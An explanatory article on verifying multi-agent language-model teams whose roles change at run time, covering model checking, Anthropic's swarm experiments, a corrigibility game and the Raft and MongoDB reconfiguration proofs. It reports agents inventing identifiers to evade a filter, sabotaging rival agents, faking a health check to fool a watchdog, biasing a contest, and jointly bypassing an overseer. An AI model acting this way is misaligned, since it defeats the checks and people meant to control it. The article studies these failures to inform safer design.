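# Verifying multi-agent AI systems that reassign roles while they run

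## What it means to reassign roles, and what "correct" means

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of running model instances, called agents, that split a job between them and send each other messages. One agent might plan a change to a program, another write it and another test it. An ordinary program called the orchestration layer starts the agents, carries their messages and assigns their roles. Computer scientists have methods, many of them decades old, for showing that a group of communicating programs can never reach a bad state. Those methods are easiest to apply when the group stays the same throughout a run. But language-model agents often hand duties to one another, start new agents and replace ones that seem stuck, so a proof about the original team may not apply once the team has changed.

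Checking each agent separately doesn't solve this problem. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They were discussing systems in which a single organisation configures and deploys every agent, and reassigning roles is hard even in that easier case.

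### Agents, roles and reconfigurations

An agent is a running instance of a language model with its own context (the text it works from), tools and identity. A role is a set of duties, permissions and allowed messages that an agent can hold and give up. People often use one word, such as "tester", for both the agent and its role, which is harmless as long as each agent keeps a single role the whole time it runs.

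Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, separates roles from agents. A user can write a role once, as a file with instructions and a list of tools, and start any number of agents from it, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. An agent can also lose its role by accident. When Claude messages certain teammates that have stopped running, Claude Code brings them back with their saved conversation. If the role file came from a project folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted, however, the teammate returns with the same name and memory but without the role's instructions or tools.

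A reconfiguration is any change during a run to which agents exist, which roles they hold, or which other agents they may message. Current products offer at least three kinds of reconfiguration.

In a role swap, duties move between agents that already exist. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a triage agent that can hand a customer's conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent, which then becomes responsible for the reply. This handoff is not strictly a swap, because the triage agent takes on no duties in return. If a manager agent instead calls the specialist as a tool, the manager stays responsible for the reply and no role moves. In the handoff pattern of Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer declares the agents and which agents can transfer to which, and the agents decide when to transfer and to whom (Microsoft, 2026).

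A helper is an agent that another agent starts during the run. Claude Code calls its helpers subagents, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes each as having its own context, instructions, tools and permissions. The language model chooses when to start one by matching the task against a short description. Products set different limits on which agents can start others. In Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, teammates cannot start teammates of their own. OpenClaw, another agent framework, lets helpers start helpers to a default depth of five, with up to five active children each. Those limits would allow 3,905 helpers under one main agent, but by default only eight can run at once.

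A takeover is a reconfiguration in which one agent continues a task that another is believed to have failed. If a Claude Code teammate stops after an error, Anthropic suggests either giving it new instructions or starting a replacement to continue the work. The belief that a teammate has failed can be wrong. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it as completed, which makes it look stuck, and advises users to check whether the work is done. The lead role in these teams can't be reassigned, because the session that starts as lead stays lead for its lifetime. This limits users but makes it easier to prove properties of the team.

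### A team of four

Suppose a team has four agents. A, the planner, splits the job into tasks. B, the coder, writes patches (proposed changes to the code). C, the tester, records whether each patch passes its tests. D, the committer, merges patches into the main codebase. Any edit to a patch makes it a new patch, so an old test result cannot carry over to changed code.

Five properties cover much of what it means for this team to work correctly. In the notation, G means "in every state of the run", F means "in this state or a later one", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The letters x, p and t stand for any agent, any patch and any task.

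| Property | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Single committer | At most one agent holds the committer role | G (number of x with holds(x, committer) ≤ 1) |
| Tested merge | No patch goes in without a passing test of that same patch | G (merged(p) ⇒ passed(p)) |
| Independent tester | The agent that tests a patch did not write it | G (tested(x, p) ⇒ ¬wrote(x, p)) |
| No deadlock | While work remains, some agent can take a step | G (unfinished ⇒ some step is possible) |
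| Completion | Every task eventually finishes | G (opened(t) ⇒ F finished(t)) |

The notation comes from temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about sequences of states. Temporal logic is the most common formal language in this field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and reports that 13 of them are based on temporal logic.

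A state is a record of everything that affects what can happen next. With fixed roles, one task and one patch at a time, the state only needs to record whether the task is open, planned, written, passed or merged. A transition is a step from one state to another. When B submits a patch, the task moves from "planned" to "written". If C then records a pass, the task moves to "passed". If C records a failure, it goes back to "planned" and B tries again. The system has five states and five transitions.

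An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Tested merge is an invariant of this system because the system can enter "merged" only from "passed". A model checker automates that argument. It starts from the initial state and follows every transition until it has visited every reachable state or found a violation, in which case it prints the steps that led there.

Given the completion property, the checker would reject the team. The counterexample is a loop in which B writes a patch, C fails it, and the two steps repeat forever. There is always a next step, so the team isn't deadlocked, but the task never finishes. The designer can cap the number of attempts and then pass the task to a person, or can assume that B eventually writes a patch that passes. That assumption allows the proof to succeed, but it depends on the language model, and nobody can prove that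 the model will ever write such a patch.

Completion is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. The other four are safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* (2026) glosses safety as "does the system ever do a bad thing". The difference matters in practice because a team that does nothing is perfectly safe. For example, tested merge holds if D never merges.

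Dantas and colleagues report something similar in an experiment with agents handling customer transactions, using two open-weight models. A filter blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Blocked agents invented user identifiers to get around the filter, it blocked those too, and the task made no progress. Nobody has replicated these results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

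Liveness is also easy to get wrong on paper. Phoenix, in *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration*, gives a compact model of a supervisor that delegates tasks, retries failures and escalates to a human, along with the property that it always ends in "done" or "escalating". As printed, the model doesn't have that property. Allow three delegations in total and three retries per agent, and let the first agent fail three times. The budget is gone, so nobody can retry. The agent still has a retry left, so nobody can escalate. A second agent has never started, so the supervisor can't collect results either. That is a deadlock, in an example written to show how to rule deadlocks out, and a model checker would find it quickly. (The model also lacks any assumption that possible steps eventually happen, without which a supervisor that simply stops counts as a legitimate run.)

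A runtime monitor checks the actual run instead of a model of all possible runs. To enforce tested merge, it could keep a list of patches with a recorded pass and refuse to merge any others. It requires no advance knowledge of how the team will change, which makes it attractive when roles are reassigned. But it can't detect a violation of completion, because an unfinished task might still finish, and when agents run on separate machines, a single monitor may not observe every event.

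### The language model as an unpredictable choice

The language model is usually treated as a nondeterministic component, so verification doesn't require predicting what it will write. Wherever the orchestration layer waits for an agent, the checker explores every action the agent is allowed to take. For example, it explores both the case where C passes a terrible patch and the case where C fails a perfect one. Phoenix says to prove properties of the orchestration layer and test the language model. *TraceFix* (Xia, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) follows this division by model-checking a team's protocol before the team runs. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) also follows it, by separating the structure of the messages from the model calls that fill them.

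A safety proof of this kind is attractive because it still holds when the model changes. If no sequence of allowed actions leads to an untested merge, then no model, weak or strong, can cause one, even if it tries to.

Sources disagree somewhat about how well the classical theory fits. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also treats agents as opaque endpoints that react to messages, an idea it traces to the actor model of 1973. But it argues that because an agent's output is a random sample, specifications that assume deterministic processes must be reinterpreted "in expectation", as statements about averages. This seems to weaken safety properties unnecessarily, since a condition that holds under every possible choice holds whatever the odds are. The odds do matter for completion, because knowing that in the worst case a coder fails forever is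 of little use to a designer. The paper's other objection is harder to answer. Agents write to each other in ordinary language, and a proof about who sends what to whom won't detect when the meaning of an instruction drifts over several exchanges, because every message can still go to the right recipient in the right order.

The approach also depends on the system enforcing what each agent is allowed to do. If B has a command line and a password for the main codebase, B can merge regardless of its role description. In Claude Code, a lead that runs with permission checks switched off passes that setting to all its teammates. The proof also covers only a model of the orchestration layer, and Phoenix warns that the proof means nothing if the code behaves differently from the model.

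The largest omission is the quality of the work. All five properties can hold while the team produces software that nobody would want. For example, a tester that runs an empty set of tests and records a pass satisfies tested merge. The properties may also be wrong, particularly if a language model translated them from a written requirement. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1% of the planning problems that GPT-4o wrote in a formal language were grammatical, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original text. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and later models may well do better, but any mistranslation carries the same danger, because a checker given the wrong formula can still report no violations.

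### What reassignment adds

When roles can change during a run, the independent tester property can fail even if the coder and the tester are different agents at every moment. For example, B writes a patch as the coder, and the orchestration layer swaps B's and C's roles before C tests it. B, now the tester, takes the next patch from the queue, which is the one it wrote. Checking that the coder is not the tester was enough with fixed roles, but now the state also has to include who did what under earlier assignments.

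Suppose a fifth agent, E, joins and any agent can take any role, with one agent per role and at most one role per agent. There are then five candidates for planner, four for coder, three for tester and two for committer, so the number of possible assignments rises from one to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120. If roles can be briefly vacant during a handover, the total rises to 501.

Keeping track of who wrote and tested a patch multiplies the number of possible states. "Open" and "planned" have one possibility each, because no patch exists yet. A written patch has five possible authors, and a passed or merged patch has 25 possible combinations of author and tester. That gives 1 + 1 + 5 + 25 + 25 = 57 possibilities for the work and 57 × 120 = 6,840 for the system, compared with five for the original team. With two independent patches in progress, the system has 389,880 possible states, and with three it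 has about 22 million. A correct orchestration layer would make some of these states unreachable, but the checker has to establish that it does.

A computer can still search 22 million states by model checking, which visits each state once, however many histories lead to it. Testing is less effective because each test follows only one history, and three successive changes from a given starting assignment can happen in 119 × 119 × 119 ways, or about 1.7 million.

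Searching a system's states before a run requires knowing the possible states in advance, so static checks need a finite workflow that someone has already written down. Among the 38 studies in their survey, Dantas and colleagues found none that gives a guarantee before execution for plans that agents put together as they go. They found only two that verify multi-agent systems, and both model the team as a single state machine instead of as several agents running at once. Their search closed at the end of May 2026, and a later check found eleven relevant papers that the survey lacks. Neither TraceFix nor the work of Bollig and colleagues is in the survey, so the gap in the literature is probably somewhat narrower than it suggests.

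Helpers are the harder case. One helper that can take any of the four roles raises the number of possible assignments from 120 to 360, and three such helpers raise it to 1,680. Checking teams of five, six and seven agents proves nothing about a team of eight. If the number of helpers has no limit, there is no largest team to check, so a guarantee needs an argument that works for any number of helpers.

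## What language-model teams do when they organise themselves

A model checker must cover every role assignment a team could reach, but a real team might use only a few. If agents organised themselves in much the same way on every run, a designer could focus on that arrangement and worry less about the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude models worked with little or no fixed organisation. The agents were predictable in some respects, but rarely in ways that would help a designer.

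### Swarms that build a game

In one experiment, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried five models and three prompts. The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second told them which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

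The prompts made little difference. Every version produced a bad game, with an incomprehensible interface and a pace no human player could follow. But the roles were only instructions in a prompt, and a play tester could presumably still merge code, so this result is weaker evidence against roles than it seems. The published figures on merging and code sharing are averages over the three prompts, so readers can't tell whether having a chief executive changed how the agents worked together.

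The choice of model mattered much more. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, the share of patches merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents submitted 876 and 980 patches respectively and left most of them open, often because the patches conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their patches by working mostly apart, with the typical agent keeping to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged most of their patches while working on files other agents had written.

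The same instructions led to three quite different ways of working, depending on the model. A team designed to handle Opus 4.6's merge conflicts would have addressed a problem that Opus 4.8 mostly didn't have. Unlike a safety proof, a measurement of how often the team finishes has to be repeated for each new model.

Self-organisation worked better when the agents didn't depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools, took up specialities that nobody had assigned, and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Independent agents, each with a fixed area to search, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws found by the self-organising agents lay outside those areas, and inside them the two methods used about the same number of tokens per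 flaw. However, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work, as a mistake in a shared codebase can.

### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm was told to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

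This can happen without any communication between copies, because each one draws its answer from nearly the same distribution. If one branch name has a 60% probability, about 18 of 30 agents will pick it. Distributed-systems engineers have long had to make identical programs do different things, a problem they call symmetry breaking, and they usually solve it with unique identifiers or random choices. Here the orchestration layer could have added each agent's identifier to its branch names.

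The same tendency that makes branch names clash can bring down a shared service. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Polling quickly makes sense for one agent if the others don't. Network protocols handle this by making each sender wait for a random and growing time after a failed attempt, and an orchestration layer could impose a similar rule. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on protocols, but says its success depends on the model and the prompts.

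If B and C in the team of four are copies of one model, C may well miss B's mistake. The independent tester property still holds, because C didn't write the patch, but the test provides less assurance than the property implies. Takeovers have a similar weakness, since a replacement with the same model, task and notes may get stuck where its predecessor did. It would also be wrong to multiply the copies' failure rates as if their failures were independent. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its copies did, because they will have different contexts and often different makers. But a team whose agents all start from the same model and similar role files is closer to the laboratory case.

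### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model shared a machine, and each had to translate the same Python program into a different language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with sabotage. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report itself as TypeScript in its health check so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it alone. A monitor that relied on the same health check would also have recorded the wrong program.

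How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. More capable models weren't simply more peaceful, since some Mythos agents locked their rivals out before reversing the lockout and negotiating.

A truce also doesn't finish the job, because the program can only end up in one language and at least two of the three agents have to give up what their user asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and in one of them the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents conceded. Asking a person to decide seems better, and agents did so in many of the episodes that ended well. But the underlying fault was that three agents were assigned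 a role that only one should have had. If the orchestration layer had enforced a rule like the single committer property, it would have prevented the conflict whichever model was running.

### Assigned tasks and claimed tasks

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared teams whose tasks a program had assigned in advance with teams that divided the work themselves. Each team had one to five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and had to write 20 small Python functions. In the most parallel version, 18 of the functions were independent of each other. In the most serial version, 16 formed a chain in which each function needed the previous one.

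Amdahl's law limits how much a team can speed up a task. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, s workers can finish at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. Five agents can therefore be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast when p is 0.2. The time agents spend coordinating reduces the gain further.

| Median across runs | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks claimed by agents |
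|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time taken by the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The median self-organising run was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents all announced that they had claimed task 1. They were copies of one model reading the same list, so it isn't surprising that they all started at the top. Their plans also differed, as one planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. However, self-organising teams lost less time to slow members, because a free agent could pick up whatever was left.

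The orchestration layer prevented agents from claiming a task until its prerequisites were complete. But one Claude agent that was still blocked on task 5 reported that the code for tasks 6 to 16 was already written. Apparently the rule covered claiming a task but not editing its file. A model checker would easily find this kind of gap if the model included both actions.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of assigning tasks in advance, because the program knew every dependency and gave each chain to a single agent. Real projects rarely come with a full list of dependencies. But the figures for self-organising teams are also somewhat too favourable, because only those teams ran out of time, and Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated those runs and left out any that still didn't finish. Assignment helped a lot here, while prescribed roles helped little in the game experiment. A likely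 reason is that a list of task numbers gives each agent its own files, while agents on a "core programming" team still have to work out who edits what.

Teams can also fail in ways other than collisions. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven frameworks into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. Most of the runs used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 period, so the overall failure rates of 41% to 86.7% are weak evidence about current systems. The types of failure have probably changed less. Repeating steps, not noticing that a task was complete and stopping too early together made up 34% of the failures. Missing or incorrect checks made up another 17%, and agents departing from their roles made up only 1.5%.

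Enforcing roles would therefore have directly prevented few of those failures, although changing who had authority sometimes helped. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, one agent could end a discussion without the chief executive agent's consent. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, task success rose by 9.4%. Adding a check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6%.

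Testing finds common failures quickly but can miss rare ones even after many runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into broad categories and 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but, on average, only 81% of the specific types, and even samples of 2,000 occasionally missed a type. Some systems also learn how to organise their agents. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that one training method can produce different collaboration structures when repeated, so test results from one trained version may not apply to the next.

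### Properties that members have and groups lack

Reid and colleagues warned that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) used game theory to prove a precise version of this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, change it or switch it off. They showed that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group.

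In the single-agent version of the game, an agent can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which the agent doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows u but makes mistakes, approving the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative. If its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The agent therefore defers when it is unsure enough about the action's value, and it has to be more unsure if it expects the person to make more mistakes.

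Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, with σ = 1 and β = 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split a budget and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table shows the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
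|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. If agent 2 acts or waits, agent 1 prefers to act. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also prefers to act. Both agents acting, which bypasses the manager, is therefore the only pair of choices that neither would change alone. If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, and the agent expects that to lose money.

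The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Suppose each agent values its own campaign at v and the other's at −v. With the same budget split, both acting is stable whenever v is above 0.3, and agents pass the individual test for v up to 0.5. The result requires a fallible manager, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the agents expected the manager always to choose the best option. It also requires the campaigns to interact. When their values simply add up, whatever agent 2 does changes the value of all of agent 1's options by the same amount, so agent 1's preference stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues show that corrigibility then carries over to groups of any size. The values of patches to the same file don't add up in this way, and neither do those of campaigns that share a budget.

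Language-model agents don't exactly maximise expected value, and they usually communicate and act in turn, so the theorem can't predict how often a real team would bypass its overseer. But one counterexample is enough to show that testing each agent's corrigibility separately doesn't establish that the team is corrigible.

Anthropic found a comparable gap in a simpler ability. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17% to 36%.

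Some properties carry over to a group. If every step an agent can take keeps tested merge true, then a team of any size keeps it true, because the team's run is those steps in some order. This argument needs a complete list of the steps. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes several incidents that came to light in 2026 in which agents communicated through channels their designers had not declared. Even a declared channel can carry more than its designer intended. In a pricing game, Anthropic removed all direct communication between competing sellers, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. This matters for any proof that assumes agents influence each other only through declared messages.

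### Using fewer agents

The practical response to these problems is to use fewer agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to fold unneeded helpers back into one main agent, which loads instructions and tools as it needs them. In several customers' systems, a single agent of this kind frequently did better work than a team of helpers, often faster and more cheaply. Some companies had copied their organisation chart by giving each department its own helper. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) highlights the advice's point that each handoff loses detail because it is a summary, and reports that one customer's single agent ran about twice as fast. The customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the comparisons.

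Anthropic still recommends helpers for parallel tasks, for work that would overload one agent's context, and for cases where one agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that helpers are useful mainly because they keep material out of the coordinator's context, though he bases this on a single incident.

Fewer agents also make verification much easier. The team of four could become a team of two, with one agent planning, coding and committing and the other testing. A single agent would break the independent tester property. The tester should preferably run on a different model, so that it is less likely to share the author's blind spots. If the two agents can swap roles, there are 24 states, counted the same way as the 6,840 for five agents and one patch. However, the agent that writes the patches also has the password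 to merge them, so the orchestration layer has to check for a passing test before every merge.

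## Replacing members of a running system: the Raft error and the MongoDB proof

Any team that can replace a member during a run needs its parts to agree on who the current members are. Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. MongoDB (2025), whose database runs on groups of servers, explains that these groups must change over time so that failed servers can be removed or replaced.

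In 2014 Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published Raft, an algorithm that many production systems now use to keep servers in agreement. Ongaro's dissertation of the same year included a simple procedure for changing which servers belong to the group, but the procedure had an error that could, in rare cases, erase decisions the group had already made.

### How Raft servers agree

Raft keeps a copy of one log on every server. The log is an ordered list of entries, such as database writes, and all servers apply the entries in the same order, so their copies of the data match. One server, the leader, adds each new request to its own log and sends it to the others. Once a majority of the servers have stored the entry, the leader marks it as committed, meaning it is permanent and the servers can apply it.

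If the other servers stop hearing from the leader, one of them stands for election and needs votes from a majority. Each election starts a new term, numbered higher than the last. A server votes at most once per term, and it refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the higher term, or the longer log if those terms are equal.

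These rules depend on quorum overlap. A quorum is a set of members large enough to make a decision, here a majority. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one server. One majority stored the committed entry and another elected the new leader, so at least one server did both. That server would have refused to vote for a candidate that lacked the entry. A term also can't have two leaders, because some server would have had to vote twice in that term.

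Changing the membership puts this at risk, since the old and new groups have different majorities. The procedure in Ongaro's dissertation therefore adds or removes only one server at a time. When a group of n servers grows to n + 1, a majority of the old group has at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 members and a majority of the new group has at least ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. These add up to n + 2, but there are only n + 1 servers, so the two majorities must overlap. The leader writes the new member list into the log as an entry, and each server follows the latest list in its own log, even before that entry is committed.

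### Two majorities with no member in common

The arithmetic shows that each new list overlaps with the list it replaces, but not that two competing replacements overlap with each other. Suppose server 1 leads a group of servers 1 to 4 in term 1.

1. Server 1 starts to add a server u. It writes the new list to its own log, copies it to u and then loses its connection to the rest.
2. Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2 as leader in term 2. None of them has heard of u.
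3. Server 2 adds a different server, v. It stores its new list on itself, server 3 and v. That is three of the five members on the list, so the change is committed.
4. Server 1 reconnects and stands for election in term 3. Its own list also has five members, so it needs three votes. It gets them from itself, u and server 4, which has heard of neither change.
5. Server 1 copies its log to the members on its list and overwrites the committed entry.

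| Log after each event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | base | base | base | base | empty | empty |
| Server 1 proposes u | base, +u | base | base | base | base, +u | empty |
| Server 2 commits v | base, +u | base, +v | base, +v | base | base, +u | base, +v |
| Server 1 leads again | base, +u | base, +u | base, +u | base, +u | base, +u | base, +v |

The majorities {2, 3, v} and {1, 4, u} have no member in common. Servers 2 and 3 would have denied server 1 their votes, but it didn't need those votes to win. Any customer data that server 2 had committed with server 3 and v after the change would also be lost.

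The same error can happen when one leader adds a server and another removes one, or when they remove different servers. It can't happen if the group starts with an odd number of servers. For example, adding u or v to a group of three gives two possible groups of four, each needing three servers for a majority. Two majorities with no server in common would need six servers, but there are only five. The error therefore requires an even-sized group, two competing changes and a leader that loses its position at the wrong moment.

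Under Ongaro's repair, a new leader may not change the membership until it has committed an entry from its own term. Most implementations have a new leader write a blank entry anyway, so the leader only has to wait for that entry to commit.

In the example, server 2 would first have to commit a blank entry under the original list of four servers. That takes three servers, and server 1 is cut off, so servers 2, 3 and 4 must all store the entry. Server 4's last entry then comes from term 2. When server 1 returns with a log that ends in term 1, server 4 refuses to vote for it, and server 1 gets only two of the three votes it needs. If server 1 returns before server 4 has stored the blank entry, server 1 can still win and overwrite that entry. No committed entry is lost in that case, because the blank entry was not yet committed and server 2 could not yet add v.

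Raft also has an older procedure called joint consensus, which doesn't have this error. During a change, every decision needs a majority of the old members and, separately, a majority of the new ones. Two competing changes each need a majority of the same old group, so they can't both go ahead unnoticed.

### A term paper finds the error

Amos and Zhang, two students at Carnegie Mellon University, found the problem while working on a class project. Their paper, *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft distributed consensus algorithm* (2015), extended Raft's formal specification to cover membership changes, which it had left out. The dissertation's version of that specification dates from July 2014 and their paper from May 2015, so the error had stood for about ten months while companies were already putting Raft into production. Amos and Zhang wrote that they might be misreading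 the algorithm, but Ongaro confirmed the error and tried several repairs that failed before he settled on the one above.

Zhang found the counterexample by hand. The students ran a model checker, but only on simple cases. Their paper also contains a handwritten proof that a term never has two leaders, even while the membership changes, and that proof is wrong. One step claims that any majority of n − 1 servers overlaps with any majority of n + 1. For n = 4, the majorities can be two servers out of three and three out of five, which may have no server in common. The counterexample a few pages later uses such a pair. A proof checker would have rejected that step, which is a good argument for having a computer check proofs.

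### MongoDB's protocol

MongoDB's replication is derived from Raft, but its engineers designed a different method for changing members, called MongoRaftReconfig. Each server stores a member list, a version number and a term outside the log as its single current configuration. One configuration is newer than another if it has a higher term, or the same term and a higher version number. A server replaces its configuration whenever it learns of a newer one.

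Only the leader, which MongoDB calls the primary, can change the membership, and four conditions have to hold:

- Every majority of the new list overlaps with every majority of the current one.
- A majority of the current members have installed the current configuration.
- A majority of the current members have reached the primary's term.
- A majority of the current members have stored every log entry committed so far.

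The overlap condition generalizes Raft's old rule. It would also allow some larger changes, such as going from four servers to two of those four, because a majority is three servers before the change and two after it, and any three of the four must include at least one of those two. The other conditions stop an older leader from returning with a competing list and ensure that committed data survives the change.

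When a server becomes primary, it also labels its configuration with its new term, which has much the same effect as Raft's blank entry. In the example, server 2 would label the original list with term 2 and install it on servers 3 and 4 before adding v. Server 4 would then not vote for server 1, because a server doesn't vote for a candidate with an older configuration. Server 1's configuration counts as older despite its higher version number, because terms are compared first and its term is lower.

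### Inductive invariants

In *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol*, Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis (2021) proved that this protocol keeps committed entries safe. They believe it was the first machine-checked safety proof of a membership-change protocol for a system based on Raft. A model checker had already searched small versions of the protocol, but the proof covers any number of servers and runs of any length.

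It does so by means of an inductive invariant. Write Init for the condition that describes the starting states, Next for the possible steps, and Safe for the property to prove. An inductive invariant Ind is a condition that satisfies three requirements, where the prime means "in the next state":

- Init ⇒ Ind. The condition holds at the start.
- Ind ∧ Next ⇒ Ind′. If it holds now, it still holds after any step.
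- Ind ⇒ Safe. Whenever it holds, the property holds too.

The proof only ever considers one step at a time, so it doesn't matter how many steps came before.

A property can hold in every reachable state and still not be inductive. Suppose the team of four has a merge queue. When C passes a patch, the orchestration layer puts it in the queue, and D merges whatever the queue contains. Tested merge holds in every run. It also holds in a state where an untested patch is in the queue and D hasn't merged anything, but it fails once D merges the patch. The team can never reach that state, but the property alone doesn't rule it out, so the proof fails. The property becomes inductive when combined with a second condition, that every patch in the queue has passed its tests.

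In this case the missing condition is obvious. A real protocol may need dozens, each true in every reachable state but strict enough to rule out the states that cause trouble. Each new condition must also still hold after every step, and proving that may require another condition. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues, who wrote the first machine-checked safety proof of Raft, needed 90 invariants, and proving one often forced them to strengthen others and update the rest of the proof. Yao, Tao and colleagues (2022) write in *DuoAI* that finding the inductive invariant is often the hardest part of such a proof.

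Schultz and colleagues spent one to two person-months finding their invariant. They proposed a candidate, then used a model checker to sample states in which it held and look for a step that broke it. From each such step they learned that the candidate was missing something, but not what to add. The final invariant has 20 parts, one of which requires only that every configuration contain at least one server.

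The protocol has eight kinds of step, and each must preserve all 20 parts, which gives 160 goals to prove. Proving them took about four more person-months. The finished proof and specification total 3,189 lines, and a laptop checks them in about 38 minutes. The Raft proof by Woos and colleagues was much larger, at about 50,000 lines and 18 months of work, but it also produced a program that runs. That proof didn't cover membership changes.

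The MongoDB proof covers safety but not liveness, so it doesn't rule out a group getting stuck halfway through a change. It also applies to a deliberately simplified description of the protocol, and MongoDB's actual code could differ from that description.

### Proofs written by language models

Half a year of expert work is too much for most agent teams, whose designers may change the workflow every week. But the work needed for such proofs has fallen sharply in 2026. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026), a post by an author of the MongoDB proof, describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a 12-part invariant for an abstract version of Raft. The model proved that each part still holds after every step, with little or no human help and at most about 30 to 40 minutes of model time per part. In the author's experience, this used to take a very capable graduate student months or longer.

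Raft is an unusually easy subject because there is a lot of material about it online and people had already found the invariant. The author still prefers model checking for practical engineering because it is easier to repeat after the design changes. This advantage seems even more relevant to agent workflows than to databases.

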